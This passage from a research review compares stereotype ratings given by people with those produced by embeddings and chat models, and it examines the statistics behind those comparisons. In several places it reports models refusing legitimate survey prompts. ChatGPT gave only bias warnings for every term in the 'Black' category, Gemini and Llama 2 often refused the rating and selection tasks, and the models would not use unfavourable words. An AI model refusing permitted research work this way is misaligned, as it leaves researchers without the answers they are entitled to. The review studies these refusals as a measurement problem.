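Suppose a respondent describes a group as friendly, religious and liberal. "Friendly" is high on Sociability. The other two answers are about Beliefs, but "religious" counts as 1 and "liberal" as −1, so their average direction is zero. On a rating scale for Beliefs, this group might well get the same middling rating as a group whose beliefs nobody thinks about. The two groups differ in the free descriptions, where Beliefs has a representativeness of 2/3 for the first and 0 for the second.

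The best-known example comes from the third study in the article, in which 402 people each described six of 87 groups, giving three answers per group. Respondents rated doctors and nurses about equally high on both warmth and competence, but in their own words they wrote more about competence for doctors and more about warmth for nurses. The pattern was similar for Black and Asian people. Both groups received average ratings, but respondents gave more answers about warmth for Black people and more about competence for Asian people. Obese people and poor people received some of the lowest ratings on both dimensions, yet respondents wrote comparatively little about warmth or competence and more about appearance, health and emotions.

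The more of a respondent's free answers concerned warmth, the more closely their warmth rating predicted how positively they thought society views the group overall. Among respondents who gave no answers about warmth, a one standard deviation difference in the warmth rating was associated with a difference of 0.34 standard deviations in this overall judgment. When all three answers were about warmth, the figure was 0.43. For competence, the corresponding figures were 0.18 and 0.32. These increases are statistically significant but modest, and most of the scales' predictive power does not depend on the free answers.

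### Comparing other texts with the ratings

*How Does Stereotype Content Differ across Data Sources?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2024) uses the ratings from the first study as "gold standard" data to test whether ordinary text can reproduce them. The researchers needed groups that appeared in every dataset, which left ten occupations: politicians, teachers, CEOs, scientists, bankers, accountants, engineers, farmers, lawyers and nurses. For each occupation, they averaged the answers of about 57 raters and rescaled the result to run from −1 to 1.

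They compared these averages with four kinds of text:

- The respondents' own free answers, each placed in the sentence "These people are always ___".
- StereoSet, a collection in which crowdworkers wrote stereotypical sentences, with about 55 per occupation.
- Answers from ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version of September 2023) to three prompts about adjectives, stereotypes and common beliefs in North America, with about 81 per occupation.
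- Tweets from 2022 by users in the United States and Canada in which an adjective follows the group, as in "nurses are angry". This filter reduced the average from about 119,000 tweets per occupation to 2,830.

Before scoring a sentence, they replaced the group's name with "these people" to keep the model's associations with nurses or bankers from affecting the result. A version of RoBERTa then turned the sentence into an embedding. They scored the sentence on each dimension much as Kozlowski's team scored single words, using the survey's adjectives and their opposites as the two ends, and averaged the scores over all of a group's sentences. They tuned the method on a separate list of adjectives, where it picked the correct end 95% of the time. Using a separate list is better practice than choosing a measure by its fit to the ratings later used to test it, as Joseph and Morgan did.

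But averaging mixes direction with representativeness, while a survey rating is meant to capture direction alone. Suppose 60 of 100 sentences about one group describe it as dishonest, scoring −0.8 each, and the rest score zero. The group's average is −0.48. If only 10 of 100 sentences about another group do so, its average is −0.08. Survey respondents might still rate the two groups as equally dishonest, so the text scores and the ratings could disagree even if the text perfectly reflected what people think.

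The table shows the standard deviation of the ratings of the ten occupations, and Spearman's rho for how well the texts reproduced the order of those ratings. The standard deviations are calculated from the ratings that Fraser and colleagues print.

| Dimension | Lowest rating | Highest rating | Standard deviation | Agreement with the texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | Politicians, −0.60 | Farmers, 0.60 | 0.46 | Above 0.5 for every source |
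| Status | Farmers, −0.43 | CEOs, 0.73 | 0.41 | Above 0.5 for every source |
| Ability | Politicians, −0.11 | Engineers, 0.86 | 0.27 | Higher than for Assertiveness, except in StereoSet |
| Sociability | Lawyers, −0.09 | Nurses, 0.57 | 0.22 | ChatGPT 0.56, StereoSet 0.43, Twitter negative |
| Beliefs | Scientists, −0.19 | Farmers, 0.63 | 0.22 | Moderate for every source |
| Assertiveness | Farmers, 0.23 | CEOs, 0.64 | 0.13 | Respondents' own words 0.53 |

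Agreement was best and most consistent for Morality and Status. Fraser and colleagues suggest that people care a great deal about whether someone is a friend or a foe, and that status is an obvious thing to mention about an occupation. Another, simpler explanation is that the ten occupations in the table differ most on these two dimensions, and widely spread ratings tend to give high correlations, as in the embedding studies. On Assertiveness, all ten averages lie within 0.8 of a point on the original five-point scale, so neighbouring occupations are about 0.09 points apart on average. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the average of 57 has a standard error of 0.13. A new set of respondents could easily put the occupations in a different order, so a text measure cannot be expected to match the order from this survey.

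The negative result for Twitter has a different cause. During the pandemic, people wrote that nurses were "frustrated and tired", which the method scored as unsociable. Others joked that accountants were great fun. Tweets like these describe a situation or make fun of a stereotype. Averaging thousands of them doesn't cancel the errors if most are in the same direction.

### Are the respondents' own words an upper bound?

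Fraser and colleagues treat the free descriptions as a likely upper bound on how well language can reproduce the ratings. The same people gave both within minutes, so differences between samples can't explain a mismatch. If these descriptions don't reproduce a rating, tweets by other people are unlikely to reproduce it well.

This is a sensible benchmark but not a strict limit. About 57 people gave six answers each, or some 340 words per occupation, and a larger body of text from other people could average out more noise. The benchmark also depends on how one scores the words. Fraser and colleagues tried counting them with the dictionaries, which usually did worse than their own method but better on Assertiveness.

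The benchmark performed worst on assertiveness (rho = 0.53), mainly because of farmers. Respondents rated farmers the least assertive of the ten occupations, but farmers ranked second highest when assertiveness was measured from the respondents' free descriptions. The researchers think respondents understood "assertive" on the scale as pushy or demanding. In the free descriptions, many called farmers hard-working or strong, which the method counts as signs of assertiveness.

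With ten occupations, the formula for rho becomes 1 − Σd²/165. Farmers are eight places off, which adds 64 to the sum, and eight other occupations must each move down a place to make room for them, which adds another 8. Even if the text had put the other nine in exactly the survey's order, rho would have been only 0.56. Leaving farmers out raises the actual result from 0.53 to at least 0.95. The low correlation is therefore almost entirely due to a disagreement about what "assertive" means when people apply it to farmers, rather than a general failure to measure assertiveness.

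Removing one item can raise the correlation from 0.53 to 0.95, so it is not very informative. With ten items, rho has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level. ChatGPT's 0.56 for Sociability falls short of that, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.9. The data therefore can't show that ChatGPT reproduces the Sociability ratings, or that it does so better than StereoSet, which scores 0.43. The results for Morality are more convincing because Fraser and colleagues describe the correlations as very high across all sources. But all four correlations use the same ten ratings, so they don't confirm the result independently.

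### What the scales leave out

Fraser and colleagues also grouped similar sentences into topics to explain the ratings. Scientists, CEOs and nurses all score 0.5 or more on Ability, but for different reasons. Respondents called scientists thoughtful and careful, CEOs savvy and cunning, and nurses hard-working and caring. Teachers get a high rating for Morality, which StereoSet's writers expressed as kindness and ChatGPT as strict discipline. The researchers picked these topics because they agreed with the ratings, so they illustrate the ratings but can't be used to test them.

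Other topics fell outside the six scales. Several sources described scientists as male and socially awkward, and nurses as female. StereoSet and Twitter both contained the antisemitic stereotype that bankers are Jewish, but it did not appear in the ratings, ChatGPT's answers or the respondents' own words. A model that had learned this stereotype could still agree perfectly with a reference standard made up only of the six ratings.

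The scales have the advantage that everyone has to answer, so they can capture stereotypes that are widely known but seldom come up in free descriptions. People rarely mention a group's politics or religion unprompted. Beliefs made up 4.2% of the answers, which would be only about 14 of the 340 words per occupation. Yet the same respondents rated farmers at 0.63 on traditional and conservative beliefs, one of the more extreme ratings in the table.

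### Does representativeness bring models closer to people?

If representativeness matters for people, comparing models with people on direction alone could be incomplete. Nicolas and Caliskan (2024), in *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, tested this with 87 groups, represented by 1,366 terms (such as "millionaire" for rich people). They asked GPT-3.5 to list 50 characteristics that most Americans would think describe each one. Their other model, SBERT, turns text into embeddings and can't answer questions, so they took the 50 words closest to each term from a list of about 27,000. They scored the words from both models with the dictionaries.

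For the human side, 1,790 people, chosen to match the US population in race, gender and age, each gave four characteristics for three of the terms. They then rated how society views such people in general, from very negatively to very positively. About eleven people answered for each term. These are the correlations between the models' scores and the matching scores from people's free answers:

| Score | ChatGPT | SBERT |
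|---|---|---|
| Warmth, direction | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Warmth, representativeness | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Competence, direction | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Competence, representativeness | 0.50 | 0.22 |

Both models reflect human representativeness at least as well as they reflect human direction, and for warmth SBERT reflects it much better. All these figures probably understate the agreement somewhat, because only eleven people described each term, using four words each.

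A measure of direction alone can miss differences in how much of a description concerns a trait, as the test with surnames shows. ChatGPT's words about competence were nearly all favourable for people with typically Hispanic or typically White surnames, with directions of 0.93 and 0.88. But words about competence made up 31% of the description for Hispanic surnames and 43% for White ones. Some of the study's other examples are weaker. Nicolas and Caliskan present men and women as similar in direction on warmth but different in representativeness. Yet the two gaps were fairly similar in size, at 1.0 standard deviations for direction, which narrowly missed significance, and 1.4 for representativeness, which reached it.

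They then used the models' scores to predict the general human rating. R² is the share of that rating's variation that the scores explain.

| Scores in the prediction | ChatGPT | SBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 0.171 | 0.027 |
| Direction and representativeness | 0.227 | 0.130 |
| Both, and their product | 0.322 | 0.167 |

Representativeness clearly improves the prediction, since with about 500 terms, two useless extra scores would have raised R² by less than 0.01. But the outcome is a single rating from negative to positive, so the study doesn't show that representativeness helps to predict ratings of warmth or competence, the usual reference standard in this literature. The respondents also rated the terms on several specific dimensions, so the researchers could test this with their existing data.

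The largest gain for ChatGPT comes from the product of direction and representativeness, perhaps because the product approximates the net share of high words in the whole list. Direction is roughly the number of high words minus the number of low words, divided by all the words on that dimension. Suppose one list of 50 words has 15 warm words and 5 cold ones, and another list of 50 has 3 warm and 1 cold. Direction is 0.5 for both, but representativeness is 0.4 for the first and 0.08 for the second. The products, 0.2 and 0.04, equal the net shares of warm words in the two lists, (15 − 5)/50 and (3 − 1)/50.

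A direction score from four words is also much less reliable than one from twenty, since a single odd word can change it a lot. Direction should therefore predict better with more words, even if representativeness had no psychological importance. The human study by Nicolas and colleagues avoids this problem because its direction scores came from rating scales and did not depend on how many words a respondent gave. The effect was still present in that study, but it was small.

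### Do models and people bring up the same topics?

The second study, *A Taxonomy of Stereotype Content in Large Language Models* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2024), covers more than warmth and competence. It put the same request for 50 characteristics to GPT-3.5, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral are trained to chat, but this version of Llama 3 is not and only continues text. The human baseline comes from 797 people in the 87-group study and a repeat of it.

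The dictionaries, which by then held over 15,700 terms, covered 88% to 94% of the models' answers. Warmth and competence alone covered about 54% for the two chat models and 63% for Llama 3. An audit limited to those two dimensions would miss between a third and a half of what the models associate with these groups.

Across the dimensions, the models' shares correlated with the human shares at 0.94 to 0.96. In both, the facets of warmth and competence were the most common, and topics such as health and geographic origin were rare. The comparison averages over all 87 groups, however, so a model that gave every group the same list of words could score just as high. The dictionaries also differ in size, and a longer list will match more words in any text. Running a random sample of English adjectives through them would show how much of the 0.95 correlation random words can produce. The correlations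 for individual terms in the other study, 0.44 for warmth and 0.50 for competence, are better evidence of whether a model brings up the same topics as people do for the same groups.

There was less agreement on whether the models' answers were high or low, favourable or unfavourable:

| | People | ChatGPT | Mixtral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of Assertiveness | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
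| Direction of Morality | −0.09 | 0.30 | 0.45 | −0.14 |
| Direction of Sociability | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.45 | −0.14 |
| Direction of Deviance | −0.52 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Correlation with people, direction (8 dimensions) | | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Correlation with people, favourability (14 dimensions) | | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

None of the correlations in the last two rows is statistically significant with so few dimensions, so the averages are more informative. People's answers about morality were slightly negative on average, while the two chat models' answers were clearly positive and Llama 3's were close to people's. Nicolas and Caliskan suspect that training for chat makes models more polite about groups, which fits this comparison, though the models also differ in many other ways. Chat training can't explain the difference on Deviance, where people more often called groups normal and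 all three models more often called them unusual.

This study also tested whether the full set of topics improves predictions of the general human rating. For ChatGPT, adding the shares of all the topics to a score for overall favourability raised R² from 0.553 to 0.620. This gain of 0.067 is no evidence that the extra topics help, because adding fifteen columns of random numbers to a regression on 86 groups would raise R² by about 0.08 on average.

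A later version, *What Are Chatbots' Stereotypes About?* (Nicolas and Caliskan, 2025), added ChatGPT 4.5 and found the same fourteen dimensions, though the models differed somewhat in how often they used each one. Prompts for personal and for cultural stereotypes also produced largely the same dimensions. The lists predicted how the models wrote stories about the groups, which suggests that the lists reflect more than how a model answers one particular request. ChatGPT 4.5 dates from early 2025, so even the newest model in this version is well behind current ones.

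### What free answers cost

Free answers have to be sorted by topic, and people sometimes sort them differently than dictionaries do. Nicolas and colleagues had the respondents in their 87-group study sort their own answers into the six dimensions. Respondents placed about 8% of answers under Morality, compared with about 16% in the dictionary coding. They also chose "No match" for 23%, more than for any single dimension. Fraser and colleagues cite this as a sign that the dimensions fit people's perceptions poorly. That is partly true, but respondents had only those six to choose from, and the dictionary coding assigned more than a third of the "No match" answers to other topics, such as appearance.

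Whole sentences are harder to code than single words. For *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026), four to seven people rated each of 1,633 pairs of a social media post and a target, such as women, atheists or Donald Trump. They rated how much trust, sociability and competence the post ascribed to the target, on a scale from −3 to 3. The researchers repeatedly split the raters into two halves, whose average ratings correlated at 0.76 for trust, 0.68 for sociability and 0.56 for competence. Raters had to pass repeated attention checks and earned $16 to $22 an hour, so ratings like these are expensive as well as noisy.

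Language models don't yet remove the need for human scoring. The best of the six that Ayesh and colleagues tested, GPT-4o, matched the human score exactly for 43% of the posts on trust, 44% on sociability and 34% on competence. GPT-5.2, a newer model, did no better. GPT-4o came within one point of the human score for 80% to 92% of posts, but always choosing the most common score would do so for 58% to 67%. GPT-4o is probably accurate enough to compare averages over thousands of posts, provided that its errors don't favour one group, but not to determine what a particular post expresses.

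Coverage depends on how many answers researchers ask for. In the human studies, Sociability made up 16.2% of answers when people gave six per group, but 11.6% when they gave one and had to answer quickly. In ChatGPT's lists, it rose from 7.8% of first answers to 17.5% of fiftieth answers. The human baseline for the taxonomy used three answers per group, while the models gave up to 50, so some of the differences between people and models may come from list length.

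Sometimes a model gives no usable answer. ChatGPT returned only warnings about bias for every term in the category "Black", so both 2024 studies had to drop that category from their ChatGPT results and lost one of the groups for which an audit matters most. Indirect requests may avoid such refusals. Ostrow and Lopez had models write creative text as well as answer survey questions, and Le Jeune and colleagues collected stories from models and then had 247 people judge how harmful the associations in them were. In the second design, people rate what the models wrote, so researchers don't have to guess beforehand which traits to put on the scale. These ratings provide a reference standard for harm, but they can't show whether people hold the same stereotypes.

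## The same survey questions put to people and to chat models

Researchers can ask a chat model the same survey question they ask people, in the same words and on the same scale. They can then compare its answers with human ratings without first sorting free descriptions into topics.

An embedding score is a by-product of how people write about a group, whereas a chat model's rating is an answer to a question about public opinion. The model can produce a good answer from text that discusses stereotypes, including the psychology articles that report the surveys.

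### StereoMap and the clusters of 2002

In *STEREOMAP* (2023), Jeoung, Ge and Diesner turned the questionnaire of Fiske and colleagues into prompts for OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Google's Bard, all since replaced. The models got the same societal instruction and five-point scale as the 2002 respondents. In a second version, the models first had to give keywords and reasons, which the researchers hoped would improve the ratings. They averaged the results of ten runs.

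They then sorted the groups into five clusters by warmth and competence, using k-means, an algorithm that puts nearby points into the same cluster. They chose five because Fiske and colleagues had used five. K-means always returns the number of clusters it is set to find, so agreement has to be judged by which groups end up together rather than by the number of clusters.

Jeoung and colleagues compare the models' clusters with the human ones by eye for 24 groups. All three models put homeless people in a cluster rated low on both warmth and competence, and elderly people in one rated higher on warmth than on competence, as people had done. Bard's cluster of competent but cold groups contained men and Asian, Jewish, rich, educated and professional people, exactly as the human one did. GPT-3.5, however, put Black people and Native Americans in the lowest cluster with homeless people, while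 the 2002 respondents had put both in the middle.

In the human data, 52 pairs of groups share a cluster. Davinci kept 22 of these pairs together and GPT-3.5 kept 20, compared with about 11 if the groups were shuffled at random among each model's clusters. Bard has no cluster for two of the groups, and it kept 28 of the remaining 46 pairs together, compared with about 9 by chance. All three models did better than chance, but Davinci and GPT-3.5 separated more than half of the pairs.

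Ostrow and Lopez later credited StereoMap with establishing a correlation between the models and the 2002 survey, but StereoMap's main text reports no such correlation. The correlations it reports are between a model's own answers, for example between its ratings of a group's warmth and its ratings of how much pity people feel for that group.

The comparison of emotions with human findings is also made by eye, and the match is weaker than the article suggests. According to the theory, people pity groups they see as warm but incompetent, but in all three models, pity was highest for the cluster rated low on both warmth and competence. The article describes the cluster with high envy ratings as warmer than it is competent in one place and as more competent than it is warm in another, so it is unclear whether envy appeared where the theory predicts.

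Even a close match would have been hard to interpret, because a model could reproduce "elderly people are warm but incompetent" from a summary of the theory. The 2002 article is one of the best known in social psychology, and many later texts include its map of groups.

### A new survey of seven groups

Ostrow and Lopez largely avoided this problem by collecting new human ratings in the summer of 2024. The models they tested were already in use by then, so they can't have learned the results. Four of the seven groups (nonbinary, lesbian, bisexual and heterosexual people) were also missing from the 2002 survey.

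The 97 respondents came from Prolific. They had to be fluent in English but could live anywhere, so the "society" in the question may have been a different one for each of them. About 79% were between 16 and 35. Each person did three tasks for every group:

- **Rating:** how well a trait describes the group in society's view, from 1 to 5.
- **Selection:** which single word from a list of 20 describes the group best.
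- **Elicitation:** which other words capture how society sees the group.

The models were given the same three tasks, with some changes. In the rating task, people judged only words from the 2002 survey, while the models judged eleven words per dimension, including "nurturing" and "decisive". A reanalysis using only the words that later research had found most valid gave similar results.

The averages are in Ostrow (2024), in *Shrill Girls and Soy Boys*, the master's thesis behind the article. Each cell shows warmth, then competence.

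| Group | People | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 3.55 / 2.62 | 4.01 / 3.23 | 3.86 / 2.85 | 3.65 / 3.26 |
| Men | 2.13 / 3.95 | 2.94 / 3.90 | 2.82 / 3.92 | 2.89 / 3.55 |
| Heterosexual people | 3.24 / 3.72 | 3.31 / 3.76 | 2.96 / 3.50 | 3.23 / 3.55 |
| Gay men | 3.10 / 2.98 | 3.42 / 3.10 | 3.30 / 3.05 | 3.59 / 3.14 |
| Lesbians | 2.64 / 3.13 | 3.46 / 3.19 | 3.21 / 3.16 | 3.25 / 3.19 |
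| Bisexual people | 2.88 / 2.82 | 3.27 / 2.98 | 3.51 / 2.96 | 3.18 / 3.04 |
| Nonbinary people | 2.60 / 2.27 | 3.04 / 2.84 | 3.51 / 2.92 | 3.18 / 3.05 |

Calculated from these averages, Spearman's rho between each model's ratings and people's is:

| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Competence | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.70 |

With only seven groups, rho has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. Gemini's coefficient for competence is clearly above that threshold. GPT-3.5's for competence and Llama 2's for warmth are right at it, and the other three are below it.

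Such coefficients are also sensitive to small changes in the ratings. People rated lesbians only 0.04 points warmer than nonbinary people. If a few respondents had answered differently and reversed that order, GPT-3.5's coefficient for warmth would have dropped from 0.75 to 0.61.

A decent coefficient can also hide a reversal. People rated heterosexual people 0.60 points warmer than lesbians, but all three models that Ostrow and Lopez tested rated lesbians warmer, though Llama 2 did so by only 0.02. Ostrow and Lopez conclude that the models preserve the relative perception of the groups, yet anyone using the models to find out which of these two groups society sees as colder would get the wrong answer from each of them.

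### Higher ratings, closer together

Eight of people's 14 average ratings were below 3, the middle of the scale, compared with five of Gemini's, three of GPT-3.5's and one of Llama 2's. Averaged over the seven groups, the models' warmth ratings were 0.40 to 0.47 points higher than people's, and their competence ratings were 0.12 to 0.22 points higher.

The difference between the models' ratings and people's varied from one rating to another, so a researcher cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. GPT-3.5 rated lesbians' warmth 0.82 points higher than people did but heterosexual people's warmth only 0.07 points higher, which caused the reversal. None of the models rated men's competence higher than people did.

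The models also distinguished less between groups. People rated men 1.68 points more competent than nonbinary people. The gap was 1.06 points for GPT-3.5, 1.00 for Gemini and 0.50 for Llama 2. A low rating from one of these models therefore corresponds to a lower rating from people, by an amount that depends on the model.

Training in politeness is a likely cause of the gap, since it would raise the lowest ratings most. The selection task supports this. People chose from ten favourable words and their opposites, such as "warm" and "cold", but Ostrow and Lopez had to remove the opposites from the models' list because the models generally refused to use them. The timing of the survey may also contribute. Ostrow and Lopez point out that polarised news coverage in the summer of 2024 could have influenced people's impression of what society thinks, while a model's training text covers many years.

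Readers can also misread a low rating. In a sample answer that Ostrow prints, GPT-3.5 gives "homosexual groups" a 2 and explains it with the keywords tolerance, acceptance and lack of understanding. These keywords describe how society treats gay people rather than any trait it attributes to them. If the rating has the same basis, it measures stigma, which is related to stereotype but distinct from it. Human respondents could make the same mistake, but the survey didn't ask them for reasons, so nobody can tell how often people or models did this.

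Running each prompt ten times shows how stable one model's output is, but it can't replace the disagreement among 97 people. If the model misreads the question in the same way each time, the average will contain the same mistake.

### Gemini's pattern and the role of refusals

Ostrow and Lopez found that Gemini differed most from people. It nearly always rated warmer groups as less competent, with a rank correlation of −0.99 between its warmth and competence ratings, compared with −0.21 for people. Heterosexual people came second on both dimensions in the human survey, but second for competence and sixth for warmth in Gemini's ratings.

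Yet Gemini has the highest competence coefficient of the three models. Correlating one dimension at a time can't detect this problem, even though the stereotype content model is about how warmth and competence combine. Plotting the groups on both dimensions, as Ostrow and Lopez did, is a simple way to detect it.

The prompt format may explain part of Gemini's odd pattern. Gemini often refused the main rating prompt, which asks about one trait at a time. To get enough answers, the researchers ran alternative prompts, which listed all 22 traits at once, twenty times per group. A model given "nurturing" and "assertive" in the same list may contrast them more than one that rates each separately. Gemini's averages therefore rely more on the list format than those of GPT-3.5, which never refused a survey prompt. Giving all three models only the list format would show how much of the difference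 remains.

Refusals depended more on the type of prompt than on the group. Llama 2 refused so many selection prompts that Ostrow and Lopez left it out of that comparison, though it handled the single-trait ratings well. Gemini and Llama 2 refused most often for heterosexual people, least often for men and second-least often for bisexual people. Because of these refusals, different models answered different sets of questions, but the missing answers were not simply those about the most sensitive groups.

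### The words that ratings miss

In the elicitation task, the models' polite answers left out many of the negative stereotypes that people gave. For nonbinary people, human respondents most often gave "confused", "weird", "brave", "lost" and "weak", while GPT-3.5 most often gave "inclusive", "diverse", "empathetic", "courageous" and "progressive". For bisexual people, the most frequent human answers included "confused", "insecure" and "promiscuous", while GPT-3.5 gave "fluid", "open-minded" and "misunderstood".

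Ostrow and Lopez judge GPT-3.5 to be the closest to people across the three tasks, based partly on how many elicited words concern warmth or competence. But GPT-3.5 repeats the fewest of people's most common words. People's five most frequent words for each of the seven groups make 35 entries. GPT-3.5's lists share five of them, Llama 2's share seven and Gemini's share nine, including "flamboyant" for gay men, "masculine" for lesbians and "confused" for bisexual people. Counting exact matches is a crude measure, since "courageous" and "brave" don't count as a match. Still, Gemini had the strangest ratings and came closest to repeating the stereotypes people reported, so which model agrees best with the survey depends on the task.

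### Newer models and the same sliders

Two studies from 2026 gave the same material to people and more recent models. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, 83 Dutch speakers and seven models released in 2025 rated Straattaal and standard Dutch on six sliders from 0 to 100. Straattaal is an urban variety with many borrowed words, such as "doekoe" for money. Each slider ran between opposites, such as young and old or with and without a migration background. Each model answered eight versions of the instructions five times.

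On the separate ratings of the two varieties, the models' rank correlation with people ranged from 0.37 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.94 for GPT-5.1. Much of this agreement is easy to get, even for the better models. Six sliders and two varieties give twelve averages. If people put six of these clearly on the high side and six on the low side, a model that got only the sides right and ordered the ratings within each side at random would have an average rank correlation of 0.76.

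Subtracting the rating for standard Dutch from the rating for Straattaal removes this advantage and shows on which traits the two varieties differ most. The table gives these differences for people and for the models with the highest and lowest agreement. A positive number means the rating fits the usual stereotype of Straattaal.

| Straattaal compared with standard Dutch | People | GPT-5.1 | Gemma 3 12B |
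|---|---|---|---|
| Migration background | 45 | 50 | −2 |
| Negative overall | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| Young | 42 | 22 | 29 |
| Low social class | 36 | 45 | 40 |
| From the Randstad, the urban west | 29 | 7 | 17 |
| Male | 25 | 9 | 20 |
| Rank correlation with people | | 0.71 | −0.54 |

With six differences, rho has to reach about 0.89 to be significant, and no model reaches that, so the individual numbers are more useful. GPT-5.1 is close to people's ratings on migration background and rates the class difference slightly higher than people do, but its overall judgement of Straattaal is far milder. Part of that gap arises because the averages include prompts that told the model to answer as a Straattaal speaker, and with these prompts the models rated Straattaal more positively than standard Dutch.

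The second study, *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues, 2026), concerns individuals. It presented models with profiles of fictional people whose traits made them likeable, mixed or off-putting, and had the models rate from 1 to 7 how much one would want to spend time with them. In the first part, 34 models rated twelve profiles three times each. The models ranked the profiles in almost the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.95 between pairs of models, but they used the scale differently. One model's average rating was 3.87 and another's was 5.09, and the model with the widest spread of ratings had more than twice the spread of the model with the narrowest.

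For the human comparison, Mahmud and colleagues cut the set to six profiles, two of each kind, and recruited 198 people, who put the three kinds in the same order as the models did. This is unsurprising because the researchers had designed the profiles to differ. Ordering the three kinds correctly and guessing the order within each pair gives an average rho of 0.91.

The difference in scale use is more informative. The models rated the likeable profiles higher than people did and the off-putting ones lower. That is the opposite of the narrow range in Ostrow and Lopez's survey, so chat models don't always avoid the ends of a scale. One reason may be that criticising the badly behaved people in these profiles doesn't mean criticising a social group. Averaging may also contribute, because disagreement among respondents moves their average toward the middle, while the average for a model that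 gives nearly the same rating every time stays close to that rating. The models are also two years newer, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

### Reporting a stereotype and using it

How a chat model describes society's view matters less than how it behaves when it isn't asked to describe that view. A model could report accurately that people see women as less competent and still judge women's job applications fairly, or it could refuse to rate women at all and judge their applications unfairly.

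StereoMap asked models how economically successful a group has been and why, and their answers give some indication of what they draw on. Bard often cited sources such as the Census Bureau or the Pew Research Center, and for nurses it gave a median salary of $75,330. The two OpenAI models more often referred to the media and to how people generally view the group. These answers show that models can respond to a survey question by repeating published findings, which a respondent on Prolific is unlikely to do. They don't show that ratings of warmth have the same basis, because statistics are a sensible answer to a question about income.

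Ostrow also checked whether Llama 2's ratings match its word probabilities. She took sentences such as "[Group] are usually ___" and compared the total probability of the warm words with that of the competent words. The warm words were more likely for every group, including men, whom the model had rated as more competent than warm. This mismatch may come from the method, which left out the usual correction for common words. The order of the groups agreed better with the ratings, as competent words had their largest share for men and heterosexual people, but Ostrow calls the test inconclusive.

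For the main test, Ostrow and Lopez collected 50 pieces of creative writing per group, using five prompts such as requests for a story about a bisexual character or a description of a man. They then counted the nouns, verbs and adjectives related to warmth or competence. The results matched the human survey less closely than the models' survey answers had, though the groups' relative positions on competence were still similar.

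They also looked for words typical of each group by dividing a word's frequency in texts about the group by its frequency in all the texts. If "challenges" makes up 0.4% of the words for one group and 0.1% overall, its score is 4. Words about struggle, such as "challenges", "justice" and "messy", scored high for nonbinary people, bisexuals and lesbians. Some typical words aren't meaningful, such as GPT-3.5's top word for men, "dragon", which a single long story could produce in a collection this small.

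The stories that Ostrow prints complicate the idea that a model's stories match its survey ratings. People and GPT-3.5 both gave nonbinary people the lowest competence rating of the seven groups, but in GPT-3.5's story, the nonbinary character Alex is a gifted painter whom the villagers whisper about and later celebrate. In Gemini's story about a bisexual character, the best carpenter in the village has to leave after the elders condemn her for loving a woman. Both characters are competent, and both stories use a different stereotype, that rejection defines the lives of people from sexual and gender minorities. The warmth and competence scales have no item that measures this stereotype.

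Ostrow and Lopez conclude that the models reproduce the surveyed stereotypes in their stories. The evidence is good for women, whom the stories more often link with kindness, and for men, whom they more often link with action. The stories about minorities are also stereotyped, but largely in ways the survey didn't cover. There are also no human-written stories to compare them with. People given the same prompts might write about rejection too, since a prompt that mentions only a character's sexuality suggests that the plot should be about it.

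Other studies find both links and gaps between how models answer direct questions and what they write in other tasks. Nicolas and Caliskan found that the traits a model listed for a group predicted how it wrote stories about that group. But Le Jeune and colleagues found that every model they tested wrote stories containing associations that it classified as harmful when asked. *QueerGen* (Sosto, Martinez Pandiani and Hollink, 2026) had models complete sentences about people. Models available only through a company's service tended to produce more harmful completions when the sentence did not specify gender or sexuality. One would not expect this from a survey in which heterosexual people get the best ratings.

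In a separate task in the Straattaal study, the models had to assign each word in a list to one of two names, such as Mohamed or Thomas. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with 1 meaning that every choice fitted the stereotype. Gemma 3 12B's choices leaned towards the stereotype, with a score of 0.48, although its slider ratings showed no link between Straattaal and a migration background. Across all models and instructions, the two measures correlated at 0.58, so the ratings roughly indicated which models made stereotyped choices but were unreliable for any particular model.

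In the social attraction study, fourteen models rated each of six profiles twice, once with a man's name and pronouns and once with a woman's. The average rating was 4.22 for the original versions and 4.21 for the swapped ones. In Ostrow and Lopez's study, models rated women between 0.8 and 1.1 points warmer than men when asked how society views them. The two studies used different models and scales, and a detailed profile leaves less room for a stereotype than a bare group name does. Still, a large gap in reported stereotypes evidently doesn't have to produce a gap in how models judge described individuals.

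A more direct test would use the same models and scales throughout. Researchers could ask a model how society sees each group, have it write stories about members of those groups, and remove the group names. Human raters could then judge each character's warmth and competence on the survey's items. If the model's survey answers predicted those judgements, they would be evidence about its writing. For the groups in Ostrow and Lopez's study, the raters would also need an item on hardship, because otherwise they would just rate Alex and the carpenter as warm and competent.

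## Re-analyses of the warmth and competence scales

The comparisons so far use the survey averages as ground truth and measure how close a model comes to them. Psychologists have also tested the surveys themselves, and the warmth and competence scales often fail these tests. How much this matters for language models depends on which test a scale fails and how far apart the groups are.

### What comparing two averages assumes

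One of the five words in the competence score of Fiske and colleagues is "competitive". Psychologists commonly model a respondent's rating of such a word as

rating of "competitive" = starting point + weight × perceived competence + error

Perceived competence is whatever the ratings on the five words have in common. Researchers estimate the weights and starting points with confirmatory factor analysis, which uses the differences between respondents who rate the same group. If the respondents who see nurses as more competent also see them as more competitive, the word "competitive" gets a positive weight.

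Reliability is the share of the variation in the five-word average that isn't random error. Dimensionality, a separate property, is whether the words form the two clusters the theory predicts, one for warmth and one for competence.

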